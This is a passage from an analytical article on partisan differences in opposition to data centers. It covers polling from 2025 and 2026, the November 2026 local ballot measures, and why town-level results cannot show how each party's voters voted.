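Change Research also found similar drops in support in the two parties between December 2025 and April 2026, about 6 points among Republicans and 8 among Democrats. That agrees with Politico's finding on support, but Change Research's surveys covered an earlier period and asked about building data centers around the country. Voters' support for this had already fallen from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026.

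### Polarization and agreement

Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe Americans' attitudes as increasingly polarized. The same summer, Levendusky called data centers "almost the antithesis of a partisan issue", pointing out that Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis were on the same side. PBS News described the parties as "unified" in its headline on the AP-NORC poll.

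Both descriptions can be accurate. Polarization is a change in the distance between two groups, while agreement, as Levendusky uses the term, means that most people in both groups are on the same side. If opposition rises by 20 points in one party and 7 in the other, the parties move further apart while both become more opposed.

The party gap in opposition to a local data center is between 12 and 20 points in the polls described here, which is small by the standards of American politics even if it has grown by several points. By comparison, Democrats are 52 points more likely than Republicans to worry a great deal about the quality of the environment.

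How much the parties agree also depends on whether people can stay neutral. When Gallup made respondents choose, 63% of Republicans were opposed. In Politico's July poll, Trump voters were evenly divided, with 33% opposed, 34% in favor and the rest neutral, while Harris voters were opposed by 53% to 22%. Many Republicans would probably vote against a data center if they had to choose but don't care much about the subject.

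A Republican candidate who favors data centers disagrees with many of the party's own voters, but those voters are less likely than Democrats to be strongly opposed, and politicians may respond to either fact. Wiederkehr (2026), in *July 2026 POLITICO Poll results on data centers, taxes and candidate scandals*, reports that nearly half of respondents would be more likely to vote for a candidate who proposed a data center moratorium in their state. In a Morning Consult poll described in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, both Republicans and Democrats preferred stopping construction over building more data centers and power plants.

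### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, voters in many towns and counties decided whether to restrict data centers. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, all of which also came up in Gallup's April survey.

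The industry lost in every place but one, including places that lean Republican and places that lean Democratic, so a place's usual party preference can hardly have affected which side won. The industry's one win was in a town in a state that Trump won by more than 30 points in 2024, but one town is far too little evidence that Republican areas are friendlier to data centers.

We would expect this from the polls. Gallup's question is the closest match to a ballot measure because neither offers a neutral answer. If 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans voted against data centers, as they answered in Gallup's survey, the industry would lose with 67% against it in a town where 70% of voters were Republicans and the rest were Democrats. In a town with the opposite mix, it would lose with 71% against it. The party gap would change the result by less than 5 points.

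Which side won is therefore a poor measure of the party divide. A town that voted 52% for a restriction and one that voted 80% for it both count as losses for the industry. The share of the vote would be more informative, but the measures restricted construction in different ways, so the shares might not be comparable. A strict ban could get fewer votes than a temporary pause in a town equally opposed to data centers.

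The places that voted were not a random sample of the country either, because opponents are more likely to organize a ballot campaign where a company has proposed a project and they expect to win. Local governments have also acted without a public vote. By August, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers.

Even complete results for every town would not show how each party's voters voted, because ballots are secret and officials publish only totals. For example, a town's voters could be 60% Republican and 40% Democratic, with 65% of them voting to restrict data centers. If every Democrat voted for the restriction, the other 25 points came from 42% of Republicans (25 ÷ 60). If every Republican voted for it, the other 5 points came from 13% of Democrats (5 ÷ 40). The same total is therefore possible whether Democrats or Republicans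 were much more opposed to data centers.

Comparing towns doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a mostly Republican town and a mostly Democratic town both vote 65% for a restriction. The table shows how they could get the same totals even if party made a difference.

| Town | Republicans for the restriction | Democrats for the restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% Republican, 30% Democratic | 59% | 79% | 65% |
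| 30% Republican, 70% Democratic | 51% | 71% | 65% |

In both towns, Democrats are 20 points more likely than Republicans to support the restriction. The totals match because everyone in the first town is somewhat more opposed to data centers, perhaps due to a larger proposed project or a smaller water supply. The ecological fallacy is assuming that a pattern among places also holds among the people who live in them.

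A very one-sided result can still show the minimum share of a party's voters who supported a restriction. If 80% of a town's voters were Republicans and 75% of all voters supported the restriction, at least 69% of the Republicans must have voted for it, even if everyone else did too. Results like that could show that many Republicans voted against data centers, but not whether they did so less often than Democrats. To measure that gap, a pollster would have to ask people in these towns which party they belong to and how they voted.
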